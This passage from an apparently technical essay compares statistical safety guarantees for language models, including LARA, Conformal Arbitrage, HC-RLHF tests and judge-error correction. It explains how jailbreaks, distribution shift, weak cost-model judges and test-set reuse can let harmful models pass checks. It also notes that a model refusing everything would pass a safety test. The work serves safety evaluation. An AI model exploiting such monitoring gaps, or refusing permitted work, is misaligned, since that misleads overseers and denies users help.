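| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5 | None found | – |

The method met every limit that the frozen model could reach. The multiplier grew rapidly near the strictest reachable limit, much as it does when a KL penalty makes the strictest limit unattainable at any finite weight.

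LARA's theorem gives a bound on the error in the multiplier that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. It does not directly bound harm. The theorem applies to the best policy under the KL penalty, and choosing among 20 responses only approximates that policy. Chittepu and colleagues describe LARA as a heuristic when it guides the choice of individual tokens.

The theorem also requires far more samples than the 20 responses per prompt used in the experiments. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and the search covers multipliers up to 1, its conditions require at least 2.4 million responses per prompt. A smaller $\beta$ would require more. The evidence that 20 are enough is therefore experimental.

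On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, with published reward and cost models as judges, LARA achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen, though Safe RLHF did better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. The multiplier may also have had little effect on harm as measured by an independent judge.

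*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) offers a more direct guarantee for models a developer cannot retrain. It uses calibration data to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss, such as the rate of safety violations, at or below a chosen level on the next prompt. The guarantee requires the calibration prompts and the new prompt to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

### When a test result can be trusted

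The bound of 0.1% holds only if the prompts users send come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model violates the rules on 10% of jailbreak attempts and never otherwise. If jailbreaks make up 0.1% of the test prompts, the model has a 74% chance of passing without a violation. If they later make up 5% of users' prompts, the violation rate is 0.5%, five times the bound. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for HC-RLHF and note that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

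The judge also has to recognise harm. If it catches only half of all violations and never raises a false alarm, a clean test of 3,000 prompts bounds the true rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for both kinds of error by having people label a small sample. If the judge flags a share $T$ of harmful responses and a share $F$ of harmless ones, and the true violation rate is $p$, it flags

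$$F+(T-F)\,p$$

of all responses. With $T=0.8$ and $F=0.1$, a true rate of 5% would produce flags on 13.5% of responses. But people have to estimate $T$ and $F$ from limited data. With 100 harmful and 900 harmless labelled responses, and 10,000 more that only the judge has scored, the method would certify a rate below 5% only if the judge flagged fewer than about 11.8%. That corresponds to an estimated violation rate of 2.6%.

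HC-RLHF uses the same cost model for training and testing, so the test will accept harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. People or an independent judge would have to check the trained model's responses to detect them.

The bound also assumes that the developer did not use the test set to choose the model. A model with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-prompt test. If a developer tests 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Testing each model at a confidence level of 99.75% restores 95% confidence overall but raises the bound to 0.2%. Testing the chosen model on a fresh test set would keep the bound at 0.1%. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) solves the same problem for judges by bounding the judge's error for all candidates at once. That bound remains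 valid when developers choose a judge after seeing the sample, provided that future prompts and responses come from the same distribution.

### Every optimum or one model

The ethical-weight theorem covers every state and every optimal policy of a known MDP, whereas a test covers only one trained model on one distribution of prompts. The test applies however far the model is from the optimum, and the developer can interpret a count of violations without a weight, reward scale or value for $\beta$.

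In the earlier example with a KL penalty, raising the unsafe rate from one in a million to 1% barely changed the training objective. A test of 3,000 prompts like those in the example would find about 30 violations at the 1% rate. But suppose a model always gives a harmful response to one prompt that makes up a millionth of all requests. The test has only a 0.3% chance of including that prompt, whereas the theorem, where it applies, rules out the harmful response however rare the prompt is.

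A safety test also offers nothing comparable to the theorem's guarantee of task performance, since a model that refuses every request could pass it.
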